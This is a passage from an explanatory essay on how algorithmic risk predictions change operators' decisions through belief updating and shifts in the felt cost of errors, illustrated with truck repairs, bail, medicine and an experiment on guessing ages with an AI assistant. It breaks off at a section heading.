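# How algorithmic risk predictions change human decisions: belief updating and preference change

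## What decides whether an operator acts on a risk

An algorithmic risk prediction is a software estimate, based on past data, of how likely a bad outcome is. Trucking companies use such predictions to anticipate breakdowns, courts to anticipate missed hearings and new arrests, hospitals to look for disease, and banks to anticipate default. Usually a technician, judge, doctor or loan officer makes the decision after considering the prediction and whatever else they know about the case.

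A prediction can change whether an operator acts on a risk in two ways. Through the belief channel, it changes how likely the operator thinks the bad outcome is. It can also change how much the operator minds each possible mistake, which is the preference channel. For example, a breakdown looks worse on a technician's record if a warning came first. Both channels can lead to the same action, so we need a simple model of the decision to see where they differ.

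Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied a fleet of heavy-duty trucks in which a technician looked after a few dozen vehicles. Each truck produced about 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes on a typical day, and engines broke down in about 1.5% of truck-weeks. Each week, the technician decided whether to repair each truck's engine. A repair cost about $600 on average in labour and materials. The company's staff estimated that a breakdown cost $5,000 to $10,000, including towing, the idle truck, and the damage to relations with customers and drivers.

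### The threshold rule

Suppose a repair costs c = $600, a breakdown costs B = $5,000, and a repair always prevents the breakdown. Let p be the technician's perceived risk, meaning the probability of a breakdown that she has in mind when she decides.

| | A breakdown was coming | No breakdown was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | $600 | $600 |
| Leave alone | $5,000 | $0 |

If she repairs, she pays c either way. If she leaves the truck alone, she pays B with probability p and nothing otherwise, so her expected cost is p × B. Repairing is cheaper when p × B is greater than c, which is to say when

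p > c / B.

The ratio on the right is her action threshold, here 600/5,000, or 12%. At a perceived risk of 9%, leaving the truck alone costs $450 on average and a repair costs $600, so she leaves it. At 15%, leaving it costs $750 on average, so she repairs it.

If the workshop is full and a repair would delay another truck, c goes up and so does the risk she should tolerate. If repairs prevent only four breakdowns in five, a repair saves an expected $4,000 on a truck that was going to fail, and the threshold rises to 15%. The rule treats each week separately and assumes that she cares only about average cost. Harris and Yellen's full model adds a term for a repair's effect on later weeks.

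The same rule applies wherever someone can accept a known loss to avoid an uncertain one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to a system that must either send a possibly faulty answer to a human reviewer or release it. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, find the same structure in bail, lending, police searches and medicine, and credit Pauker and Kassirer with the earliest formal versions in medicine. Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. For that case, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), one between doing nothing and testing, and one between testing and treating without a test. A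 technician who can inspect an engine before committing to a repair has a similar choice.

### Two kinds of mistake

Much of the literature states the rule in terms of mistakes. A false positive is a precaution that proved unnecessary, such as repairing a truck that would have kept running, and a false negative is a failure to take a precaution that proved necessary. Both are mistakes only in hindsight. At a true risk of 15%, repairing the truck is the right decision, even though 85 of every 100 such repairs will turn out to have been unnecessary.

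McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, write c_I for the cost of a false positive and c_II for the cost of a false negative. Taking the precaution is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_I. Skipping it has an expected cost of p × c_II. The two are equal when p is

c_I / (c_I + c_II),

and above that point the precaution is the better choice. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same fraction to decide when a factory should approve a process that might fail, with the costs of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting it in place of c_I and c_II.

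This agrees with the repair rule if we count only the avoidable cost of each mistake. A needless repair wastes the full $600, because doing nothing would have cost nothing. A missed repair wastes $4,400, which is the $5,000 breakdown minus the $600 needed to prevent it. So c_I is c, c_II is B − c, their sum is B, and the threshold is again 600/5,000, or 12%. An easy mistake is to enter the whole $5,000 as c_II. That gives 10.7%, which is too low because it includes the $600 the company would have had to spend anyway.

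The two-cost form lets us work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. A 12% threshold implies a missed repair is about seven times as bad as a needless one. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline under which doctors consider preventive drugs for a woman whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. Under the formula, that cut-off makes sense if failing to treat a woman who would develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who would not.

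### Scores, alerts and recommendations

Tools differ in how much of this calculation they leave to the person. From March 2011, the Kentucky courts used a risk score that ran from 0 to 24, with points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), judges saw a category instead of the number: low risk for scores up to 5, moderate from 6 to 13, and high from 14. Scores and categories are both risk predictions, and neither includes a recommendation about what the judge should do.

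A recommendation decides whether an operator acts on a risk. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law advised judges to set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the scoring did not change. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) describes a recommendation as a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and notes that the same prediction can be paired with many different recommendations. A legislature more worried about missed hearings could have kept the same scores and made the recommendation only for low-risk defendants.

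A recommendation adds to a prediction a view of how bad each possible mistake would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call working this out "judgment", and illustrate it with a credit card payment that may be fraudulent. A bank that has only a probability of fraud must decide how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief. It would not need to do this if it knew for certain whether the payment was honest.

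An alert falls between a score and a recommendation. It is a yes-or-no warning that predicted risk has passed a level set by whoever builds or runs the tool. Harris and Yellen class the alerts in the fleet they studied as predictions because the alerts were based only on the truck's condition, not on repair costs. But it is natural to read a warning as advice to act, and that advice can be wrong for the case at hand because the alert's level may differ from the technician's threshold.

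Suppose the system sends an alert when a truck's predicted risk is at least 10%. For a $300 repair, the technician's threshold is 6%, so she should repair any truck with an alert. A truck without one may also need the repair, since its risk could be 8%. For a $900 repair, her threshold is 18%, so she can leave any truck without an alert alone. But an alert alone doesn't justify the repair, since the risk could be 12%. Even if the alerts are perfectly accurate, she should check the sensor data herself in some cases.

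### One repair, two possible causes

In the earlier example, the truck's risk is 9%, below the 12% threshold, so the technician leaves it alone if there is no alert. She repairs it when an alert arrives.

Perhaps the alert changed her estimate. She had thought the risk was 9%, but she takes the warning as evidence of a fault she had missed and now puts the risk at 15%, which is above her unchanged threshold of 12%.

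Or perhaps she has looked at the engine, thinks the alert adds nothing, and keeps her estimate at 9%. But if the truck breaks down after she ignored a warning, her manager will want to know why, and she would pay $3,000 to avoid that conversation. A breakdown now feels like an $8,000 loss, which lowers her threshold to 600/8,000, or 7.5%. Her estimate is above that, so she acts. McLaughlin and Spiess call preferences like this recommendation-dependent.

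The maintenance log shows the same entry in both cases: alert, then repair. For the company the difference can be large.

Better beliefs reduce the total cost of mistakes, even when they increase the number of mistakes. In a fleet of 100 trucks with an average risk of 9% and no alerts, the technician repairs none, nine break down, and the company pays $45,000. The company then installs a tool with informative alerts, which flags 40 trucks with a risk of 15% and leaves 60 with a risk of 5%. The technician repairs the 40 for $24,000, and three of the other 60 break down at a cost of $15,000, for a total of $39,000. Her mistakes increase from nine missed repairs to three missed repairs and 34 needless ones. But a missed repair wastes $4,400 and a needless one $600, so the total waste falls from $39,600 to $33,600.

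Suppose 100 trucks all have alerts, and a technician who has taken the alerts into account correctly estimates that each truck has a 9% chance of breaking down. Worry about blame lowers her threshold for repair to 7.5%, so she repairs all 100 trucks, for $60,000. This prevents nine breakdowns, but the other 91 repairs are needless, and the company is $15,000 worse off than if she had repaired none. Lowering the threshold didn't help her tell which trucks would break down, so it only replaced missed breakdowns with needless repairs.

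That exchange can be worthwhile. Suppose a breakdown costs the company $8,000, but the technician had been counting only $5,000 because she never hears from the customers whose deliveries were late. Nine breakdowns would then cost $72,000, and repairing all 100 trucks would save $12,000. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the person's view of the costs differed from the organisation's from the start, extra pressure to follow the tool may improve decisions, even though it makes less use of what the person knows. So a company that sees its technicians responding to alerts cannot tell from the response alone whether it has gained. It also needs to know which channel produced the response and, if it was the preference channel, whether the old threshold was right.

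### What "preference" covers

"Preference" here has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. It includes taste, such as a technician's dislike of seeing a truck stranded, as well as fear of blame, and rules and incentives such as audits, bonuses and malpractice law. They all affect the decision by changing the felt costs c_I and c_II, which moves the threshold.

Blame tends to fall on one kind of error. A judge who releases a defendant who then misses court has made a visible mistake, but nobody finds out if the judge detains someone who would have appeared, as McKay notes. A tool can add to the pressure to avoid blame or relieve it. Harris and Yellen suggest that a technician who repairs too much out of caution may raise her threshold for repairs once she has alerts, because the absence of an alert gives her "cover" if the truck then fails.

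Legal rules can have the same sort of effect even when the operator feels no worry or dislike. *Explainability matters* (2025) considers a medical AI that gives a diagnosis without reasons. A practitioner who follows it into an error may share the liability with the manufacturer, while one who wrongly overrules it bears all the liability. Suppose that sharing halves the practitioner's damages, that there are only two possible diagnoses, and that the system is right 40% of the time. A practitioner who always follows it would owe half the damages in 60% of cases, an average of 30% of the full amount. One who always overrules it would owe the full amount in 40% of cases, so following is legally safer even though the system is wrong more often than right.

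Some researchers prefer to call blame and liability incentives and reserve "preference" for taste. Albright (2025) argues that recommendations change judges' incentives by reducing their liability for mistakes. An undated abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* attributes the effect to "preferences" instead. The two descriptions are equivalent in the threshold model, but they suggest different remedies, because an employer can change an audit policy more easily than it can change what its staff dislike.

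### Measuring the quality of a risk estimate

Researchers test whether a tool has improved someone's beliefs by comparing the risks that person perceived with what then happened. They use two measures, which detect different faults.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a technician gives each of 200 trucks a 10% chance of breaking down and about 20 do, she is well calibrated at that level. If 40 break down, she is underestimating the risk.

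AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the estimates rank trucks by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen truck that broke down had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen truck that did not, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two trucks broke down, with estimates of 20% and 8%, and three did not, with estimates of 12%, 5% and 3%. The 20% truck ranks above all three trucks that did not break down, and the 8% truck ranks above two of them. The ranking is therefore right in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

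Estimates can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. If every truck gets the fleet's average risk of 1.5%, the estimates are perfectly calibrated across the fleet, but their AUC is 0.5 because they are the same for every truck. Halving all five estimates in the example doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. But it moves the truck at 20% down to 10%, below the 12% threshold, so the technician who would have repaired it leaves it on the road.

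## How a prediction changes the estimate of risk

When an alert arrived for the truck with a 9% risk of breaking down, the technician raised her estimate to 15%. How much she should have raised it depends on how much more often alerts come before breakdowns than at other times, and on what she had already taken into account.

### Bayes' rule for an alert

Bayes' rule gives the correct change. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. If we call the estimate before a signal the prior and the estimate after it the posterior, the rule is

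posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears before a bad outcome than before a good one.

In the fleet that Harris and Yellen studied, the tool's most serious alerts came before 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of truck-weeks without a breakdown. The likelihood ratio is 21.4/2.3, or about 9.3. In the months before the company bought the tool, engines broke down in 1.43% of truck-weeks, or odds of 0.0145. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.135, so such an alert raises the estimated risk from 1.43% to about 12%.

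Counting truck-weeks gives the same answer. Of 10,000 truck-weeks, about 143 end in a breakdown, and an alert comes before 31 of those. Another 227 alerts appear in the 9,857 truck-weeks without a breakdown. So 31 of 258 alerts, or 12%, are followed by a breakdown. A breakdown is about eight times as likely after an alert as in an average week, but about seven in eight alerts are false alarms because most trucks are healthy.

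The absence of an alert is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 78.6/97.7, or 0.80, and it lowers the risk to about 1.2%. The change is small because the tool gives no serious alert before nearly four in five breakdowns.

Averaged over all 10,000 truck-weeks, the two new estimates equal the original 1.43%. Any signal that a person reads correctly should spread out her estimates without changing their average, unless the average was wrong to begin with. If technicians became more worried about the whole fleet after a tool arrived, either they had been underestimating breakdowns or they were misreading the alerts.

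### Too much weight or too little

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum: the log of the posterior odds is the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior odds. In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a more general rule that gives each term its own weight:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds.

Bayes' rule is the case in which b and d both equal one. The table shows how other weights change the estimate for an average truck after a serious alert.

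| Weight on the alert (b) | Weight on the prior (d) | Estimated risk | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | Bayes' rule |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4% | Under-response to the alert |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% | Ignoring the alert |
| 2 | 1 | 56% | Over-response to the alert |
| 1 | 0.5 | 53% | Partial neglect of the base rate |
| 1 | 0 | 90% | Complete neglect of the base rate |

Giving the alert half weight can change whether the technician repairs the truck. A $600 repair is worthwhile above a 12% risk of breakdown if a breakdown costs $5,000, and above 6% if it costs $10,000. A correct reading of the alert puts the risk roughly at the first threshold and well above the second. A technician whose estimate stops at 4% won't repair the truck in either case.

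A weight below one on the prior has the opposite effect, because breakdowns are rare. The technician forgets how rare they are and treats the alert as if it applied to a truck with an even chance of failing. A weight above one on the prior would keep her estimate too close to the fleet average.

Errors in the two weights can partly cancel each other. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the estimate after an alert is 9%, which is close to correct, but the estimate after no alert is 3%, about two and a half times the correct value. To measure the weights separately, a researcher therefore needs a person's estimates after different signals and from different starting points.

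Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, apply Grether's rule to radiologists who see an AI's prediction. They call it "automation neglect" when someone gives the AI's information less weight than their own, and "automation bias" when someone gives it more. They found automation neglect among the radiologists.

The weights measure an error but don't identify its cause. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, give two readings of Grether's rule. A person may apply Bayes' rule correctly but have only a rough idea of how informative the signal is, or may know how informative it is but combine the numbers badly. Publishing the tool's accuracy could help the first person but probably not the second. Overconfidence can also lower the relative weight a person gives the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky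 (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people under-responded to an AI more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI.

Under-response wastes information but does not by itself make a tool harmful. If someone gives the prior its full weight and the alert only half the weight it deserves, her estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough. If that estimate crosses her threshold for acting, the correct estimate would cross it too, so the alert changes only decisions that it should change. Agarwal and colleagues show in their model that AI help always improves diagnosis if automation neglect is the only error. A different mistake can leave people worse off than having no tool.

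### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio of 9.3 is right for a technician who knows only that the truck belongs to the fleet. But suppose the alert goes off whenever the coolant temperature passes a certain limit, and she has already seen a reading above that limit and raised her estimate to 12%. Given that reading, the alert was certain to appear whether or not a breakdown was coming, so its likelihood ratio for her is one and her estimate should stay at 12%.

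If she treats the alert as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by 9.3 a second time and arrives at 56%, the same estimate she would reach by giving the alert double weight. For a $900 repair and a $5,000 breakdown, her threshold for repairing is 18%, so she now pays for a repair that she was right to skip. Without the tool she would have left the truck alone, which would have cost the company about $600 on average, $300 less than the repair.

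Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal-dependence neglect. It occurs when someone ignores the connection between a prediction and the information they have already used. In one form of it, which economists call correlation neglect, the person treats the two as independent when they are correlated.

The tool's information usually overlaps only partly with what the person already knows. Suppose a high temperature reading has brought the technician's estimate to 5%, and the tool also uses oil pressure, which she hasn't checked. She needs the alert rates for trucks with high temperature readings. If alerts precede 60% of those trucks' breakdowns and appear in 20% of their other weeks, the likelihood ratio is 3 and her estimate should rise to 14%. If she used the fleet-wide ratio of 9.3, she would reach 33%, which is above the 18% threshold when her estimate should be below it. In general,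 people need to know how often the signal appears before each outcome in cases that match what they already know, but few tools come with these figures.

When two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios should be multiplied. Suppose a driver reports a knocking noise that no sensor picks up, and such reports have a likelihood ratio of 9.3, the same as an alert. Either one alone raises an average truck's risk to 12%, which doesn't justify a $900 repair. Together they raise it to 56%, and this time the figure is correct because the report and the alert are independent.

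So a tool's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to its value to a particular person. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the value an AI adds to what someone already knows can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of its value when used alone. Their example of a very large multiple is a rare disease that a doctor would treat only if it were highly probable. The doctor's observations and the AI's prediction may each be too weak to raise the probability that far, but together they can.

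Amin and colleagues then split the effect of a tool into the value of its new information and a penalty for misusing it. The tool does harm when the penalty exceeds the value. They model a person who always treats the AI's signal as independent of what the person already knows, and they vary the share of the AI's information that duplicates the person's own. When little is duplicated, even this person gains from the AI. When a moderate amount is duplicated, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a sufficiently strong one improves them. When a lot is duplicated, the person should never use the AI as an assistant, and does better to decide alone while the AI is weak and hand the decision over once it is strong. These results come from a mathematical model and assume that the person never learns to allow for the overlap.

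### Predictions from data the person can already see

The truck alerts seem to be an extreme case of predictions that duplicate available information. Harris and Yellen explain that the software computed the alerts entirely from sensor readings and fault codes that technicians could open themselves. A technician with unlimited time and perfect judgement would therefore learn nothing from the alerts.

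But evidence counts as duplicated only if the person has already used it. A technician in this fleet looked after 30 to 60 trucks, which produced 120,000 to 240,000 sensor readings a day. The trucks' computers reduced these to fault codes, but technicians told Harris and Yellen that an extremely high share of the codes were false alarms. Nobody could monitor all of this. When a technician hasn't examined a truck's data, the alert gives her new information, so a likelihood ratio near 9 is reasonable.

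The technician should therefore give the same alert almost full weight on a truck she hasn't looked at, and much less on one whose readings she has just spent an hour studying. If she uses one rule for both, she will respond too little to the alert on the unexamined truck or double-count the readings she has already studied.

### An experiment with an unexplained AI

All these calculations take the alert's track record as known. People who use a tool often have no such figures, and Kovach and colleagues ran an experiment to see how they update without them. (The "DGP" of their title is the data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the signal.)

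Each of 377 US residents looked at 160 photographs of faces online. For each face, they used a slider to estimate the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. An "AI Assistant" then gave one of two predictions, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate. Half the people pictured were over 21, though participants didn't know this, and nobody was exactly 21. Excluding 68 rounds in which the participant ran out of time left 60,252 pairs of estimates.

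The messages that Kovach and colleagues call AI recommendations work more like alerts, since an age-estimating model scored each face and the assistant gave the message "Over 21" whenever the score passed 50%. Participants did not have to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Their chance of winning a $6 bonus depended on a single estimate, chosen at random from those before and after the AI's message, and was highest if they reported what they really believed. The experiment therefore isolates the AI's effect on beliefs fairly well.

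The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the AI and told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time, used only the photograph, and correctly identified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. From those rates, a participant who treated the AI as independent evidence could calculate a likelihood ratio of 2.75 for an "Over 21" message, meaning that the message is 2.75 times as common for people over 21 as for people under 21. An "Under 21" message is four times as common for people under 21 as for people over 21.

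Participants' estimates were correct for 61.8% of faces before they saw the AI's answer and 66.2% afterwards, counting an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. The AI was correct for 76.3% of faces, and 91% of participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers as their final estimates.

Three patterns appeared in the way people moved.

- When the AI agreed with a confident estimate, people hardly moved. Those who had said at least 90% and then saw "Over 21" changed their estimates by less than one percentage point on average.
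- When the AI contradicted a confident estimate, they moved a long way. Those who had said 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after "Over 21". Those who had said 90% or more fell from 97.6% to 77.6% after "Under 21".
- When the AI contradicted an estimate close to 50%, they moved by only about eight points.

With a likelihood ratio of 2.75, an estimate of 2.5% should rise to about 7%, and one of 45% should rise to 69%. The participants raised the low estimate far too much and the high one far too little, which differs from a general tendency to under-respond.

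Kovach and colleagues turned the patterns into four tests, which they applied to the pooled data and then to each participant.

| Test | Requirement | Result in the pooled data | Participants who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Estimates do not move away from the AI's answer | Average move of 7.0 points towards it | 100.0% |
| Monotonicity | A higher first estimate does not lead to a lower final one | At least 0.70 points higher for each extra point | 97.3% |
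| Reactionary updating | Moves do not shrink as the contradiction grows | 0.26 points more for each point of contradiction | 99.7% |
| Threshold updating | Beyond some level of agreement, estimates stop moving | No movement above 62% after "Over 21", or below 31% after "Under 21" | 46.7% |

The 62% and 31% are the non-updating thresholds. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance that the person was over 21 typically left that estimate unchanged after an "Over 21" message, even though the message should have raised it to 87%.

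A participant failed one of the first three tests only by showing a statistically significant pattern in the wrong direction, so the 32 people who never changed an estimate passed all three. Threshold updating was the only test that required positive evidence, and fewer than half passed it. All four tests were passed by 44.3% of participants, and another 55.2% failed exactly one. The thresholds describe the average well, but not every participant.

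Giving participants figures on the AI's accuracy made surprisingly little difference. The upper threshold was 59% for participants who had the figures and 64% for those who didn't, the lower threshold was about 30% in both groups, and both groups left their estimates unchanged 78.6% of the time. One reason may be that the two groups had similar views of the AI by the end, putting its accuracy at 68% and 67% on average. The figures also didn't show how often the AI is right about faces like the one a participant has already looked at, which is what a careful participant would most need to know.

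### Three models of how people move

Kovach and colleagues compared three formal rules that might produce these patterns.

The *quasi-Bayesian model* is Grether's rule with an added constant that pulls every estimate towards one of the two answers. The best-fitting weights were 0.51 on the AI's message and 0.78 on the prior, which looks like under-response, in line with the radiology results. But any rule that multiplies odds produces its largest changes in the middle of the scale and its smallest at the ends, where people are most confident, because multiplying prior odds close to zero by 2.75 leaves them close to zero. Participants whom the AI contradicted instead changed their estimates most when they started near the ends and least when they started in the middle.

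The *contraction rule*, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024, does without likelihoods. A person associates each message with a representative belief and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

posterior = ε × prior + (1 − ε) × representative belief.

For "Over 21", the best fit put the representative belief at 85% and ε, the weight on the prior, at 0.70. Under this fit, people who start furthest from 85% should move the most, as they did in the data. But someone who starts at 95% should also move down after the AI agrees with them, and participants on average did not.

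*Weighted inertial updating*, which Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid proposed in 2025, treats a message as a constraint on what one may believe. "More likely Over 21" means that the probability is at least 50%. A person whose estimate already meets the constraint has no reason to change it. Anyone else finds the nearest belief that meets it, here 50%, and moves part of the way there:

posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × 50%.

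The best-fitting w was 0.44. A subjective version of the model allows the boundary to differ from 50%, because people may read more into the message than it literally means. In that version, the best-fitting boundaries were 68% for "Over 21" and 41% for "Under 21", with w at 0.59.

The next table applies each fitted rule to three starting estimates after an "Over 21" message. The participants' row is approximate because it uses averages for groups of similar estimates. The last column gives the share of the predictable variation in people's updates that each rule captured, on a scale where predicting no change scores zero.

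| | Fitted parameters | From 2.5% | From 45% | From 95% | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | | 32% | 53% | 95% | |
| Bayes' rule, independent signals | 0 | 7% | 69% | 98% | |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 3 | 10% | 62% | 95% | 42.0% |
| Contraction rule | 4 | 27% | 57% | 92% | 90.9% |
| Weighted inertial updating | 1 | 29% | 48% | 95% | 91.4% |
| Subjective version | 3 | 29% | 54% | 95% | 95.3% |

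The subjective version of weighted inertial updating fits best. The researchers fitted every rule to 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, using 100 random splits, and this version had the smallest error in all 100. It succeeds because it produces large changes when the message contradicts an extreme estimate and no change when the message agrees with the person. The simpler version is arguably more impressive because it does almost as well with a single parameter. It is also the hardest rule to fit to made-up data, so its good fit to the real data is less likely to be due to flexibility.

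Two of the three experimenters helped devise the winning model, which is a reason for some caution. They preregistered the test on held-out data but later added the contraction rule, the four tests and the measure of variation captured. When the researchers sorted participants into two types, the quasi-Bayesian model fitted about a third of them better, and the subjective inertial model fitted the other two thirds better.

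A defender of Bayes' rule could argue that participants didn't treat the AI as independent of what they saw in the photograph, and had no reason to. Kovach and colleagues accept that, without assuming independence, some set of beliefs about the AI could justify almost any change in an estimate. The exception is a prior of exactly zero or one, which no evidence can shift under Bayes' rule, yet participants often moved away from such estimates. A reported zero might be a small number rounded down, so the researchers let the quasi-Bayesian model replace reported zeros and ones with less extreme beliefs. The model still fitted worse than the other rules.

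If technicians update in this way, their response to an alert depends heavily on what they think it means. Suppose a technician's initial estimate is 1.4% and her w is 0.44. If she reads the alert as "this truck will probably break down", her boundary is 50% and her estimate rises to 29%, more than twice the correct figure. If she reads it as "the risk is at least 10%", her estimate rises to 6%, about half the correct figure. These numbers are only an illustration, because guessing ages is very different from repairing engines, but the wording of an alert could plausibly matter as much as its accuracy.

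### Learning about the world from a prediction

From a prediction about one truck or patient, a user can also learn about trucks or patients in general, because the prediction summarises past cases that the user never saw. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational user who learns this way. First, the user considers what past cases would have led the tool to make this prediction, and updates their beliefs about those cases and about how well the treatment works. Then they use the updated beliefs to choose a treatment for the current case.

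Their opening example is a cancer patient whom a tool expects to live for two months. If similar patients in the past had little treatment, aggressive treatment might extend that time. If they had the most aggressive treatment available, two months is the best that medicine could do, and palliative care is kinder. The same prediction can therefore lead to either choice, depending on how the doctor believes the patients in the training data were treated.

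A small numerical example from Nyberg and colleagues shows how a wrong belief can do damage. A patient's outcome, where higher is better, is

outcome = health + effect × dose + chance.

Each unit of dose improves the outcome by 1, and past doctors gave an average dose of 1 regardless of the patient's health. The tool uses only health, so its best prediction is health plus 1. For a new patient with health of 1, it predicts an outcome of 2.

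The doctor must choose between a dose of 1 and a dose of 0. At first she thinks the effect is probably about 1, and she will give the dose of 1 if she expects an effect above one half. Without the tool, she gives it, and the patient's expected outcome is 2.

With the tool, she tries to make sense of the prediction. She is certain, wrongly, that past doctors gave an average dose of −1. (We can think of zero as a standard dose and negative numbers as less than that.) A prediction of 2 for a patient with health of 1 then means that

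2 = 1 + effect × (−1),

so the effect must be −1. She concludes that the treatment is harmful and withholds it, and the expected outcome falls from 2 to 1. Had she known the true average dose, the same sum would have given her an effect of +1 and the right decision.

The doctor went wrong even though she reasoned correctly and the tool was perfectly calibrated. The predictions and outcomes are the same whether past doctors gave a dose of 1 and the treatment helps, or they gave a dose of −1 and it harms. She could distinguish these cases only with information about past treatment.

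This example is extreme because the doctor is completely certain. Nyberg and colleagues also simulated less certain users, who chose between a dose of 10 and a dose of 20 using a tool trained on 1,000 past patients. When the user was wrong only about the effect of treatment, the prediction largely corrected the mistake and outcomes improved. When the user was wrong about past doses, the prediction could make a correct belief about the effect less accurate and lead to worse treatment. Mistaken beliefs about the other causes of patients' outcomes changed decisions only when they were very extreme. The simulations assume simple linear relationships, a single prediction and a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so they show that this kind of harm is possible but not how common it is.

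Similarly, suppose a workshop tool rates overheating engines as low risk because technicians have always repaired them at once. A newcomer who assumes nobody repaired them will conclude that overheating is harmless.

A technician's action threshold depends on how often she thinks repairs work. A prediction that changes this belief can therefore move her threshold, even if she minds a breakdown as much as before.

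## How a prediction changes the felt cost of a mistake

A technician's threshold can also change while her beliefs stay the same, as it did for the technician who dreaded having to explain why she had ignored a warning. McLaughlin and Spiess built a formal model of people who respond this way and used it to work out when advice does harm.

### The model

The outcome will be good or bad, and the person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a technician inspecting a truck, repairing it is safe and leaving it alone is risky. The person and the machine each have a private signal about the outcome, on top of the facts available to both. The technician's signal might be a noise she heard on a test drive, and the machine's might be a pattern in sensor readings that she has no time to study. The machine uses its signal to recommend "safe" or "risky", and the person combines this recommendation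 with her own signal to decide.

The organisation loses c_I from a false positive and c_II from a false negative, and the decision-maker minds these losses exactly as much as the organisation does. But she also feels an extra loss, delta, when she goes against the advice and is wrong.

| What the person feels | Outcome good | Outcome bad |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | c_I, plus Δ_I if the advice was "risky" | 0 |
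| Risky action | 0 | c_II, plus Δ_II if the advice was "safe" |

Going against the advice and being right costs her nothing.

Suppose the advice is "safe" and her perceived risk, after taking the advice into account, is p. The risky action has a felt cost of p × (c_II + Δ_II) and the safe one (1 − p) × c_I. These are equal when p is

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II),

and above that threshold she plays safe. The same steps after "risky" advice give a threshold of

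(c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I).

Without the extra losses, both thresholds reduce to c_I / (c_I + c_II). An extra loss after "safe" advice lowers the threshold, and an extra loss after "risky" advice raises it, so each makes her more likely to follow the advice. The model also includes belief updating, because the advice changes p.

With c_I at $600, c_II at $4,400 and Δ_II at $3,000, the first formula gives the technician's 7.5% threshold after an alert. Suppose her manager also questions her about needless repairs on trucks the system had cleared, and she would pay $400 to avoid being questioned. Her threshold for a cleared truck is then 1,000/5,400, or 18.5%.

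### A worked example

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with two independent signals, H for the human and M for the machine, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad if the signals add up to 1 or more. Anyone who knew both signals could decide perfectly, but the person sees only H and a recommendation, which is "safe" if M is above 0.5 and "risky" otherwise.

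Let c_I be 1 and c_II be 3, so her threshold without extra losses is 0.25. Without advice, the chance of a bad outcome is H, so she plays safe when H is above 0.25.

When the advice is "safe", she learns that M is in the upper half of its range. This doubles the chance of a bad outcome from H to 2H, which reaches 1 at H = 0.5. She should now take the risk only if 2H is at most 1/4, so H must be at most 0.125.

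Suppose Δ_II is 4 and Δ_I is 0. A bad outcome after she ignores "safe" advice feels like a loss of 7 instead of 3. Her threshold falls to 1/8 and her cutoff on H to 0.0625.

Suppose H is 0.1 and the advice is "safe". The chance of a bad outcome is 20%. Taking the risk costs the organisation 0.6 on average and playing safe costs it 0.8, so she should take the risk. But taking the risk has a felt cost to her of 1.4, so she plays safe.

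For any cutoff t up to 0.5, the cases with "safe" advice contribute

½ × (¼ − t + 4t²)

to the organisation's expected loss, where the half at the front is the probability of getting that advice. The sum is lowest at t = 0.125, where it is about 0.094. At 0.0625 it is about 0.102. The whole increase comes from cases in which H lies between the two cutoffs. In those cases the chance of a bad outcome averages about 19%, so playing safe costs 0.81 on average and taking the risk costs 0.56. The person's own signal was reassuring enough to justify overruling the machine, and the extra loss stopped her from using it.

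### Why more obedience can mean worse decisions

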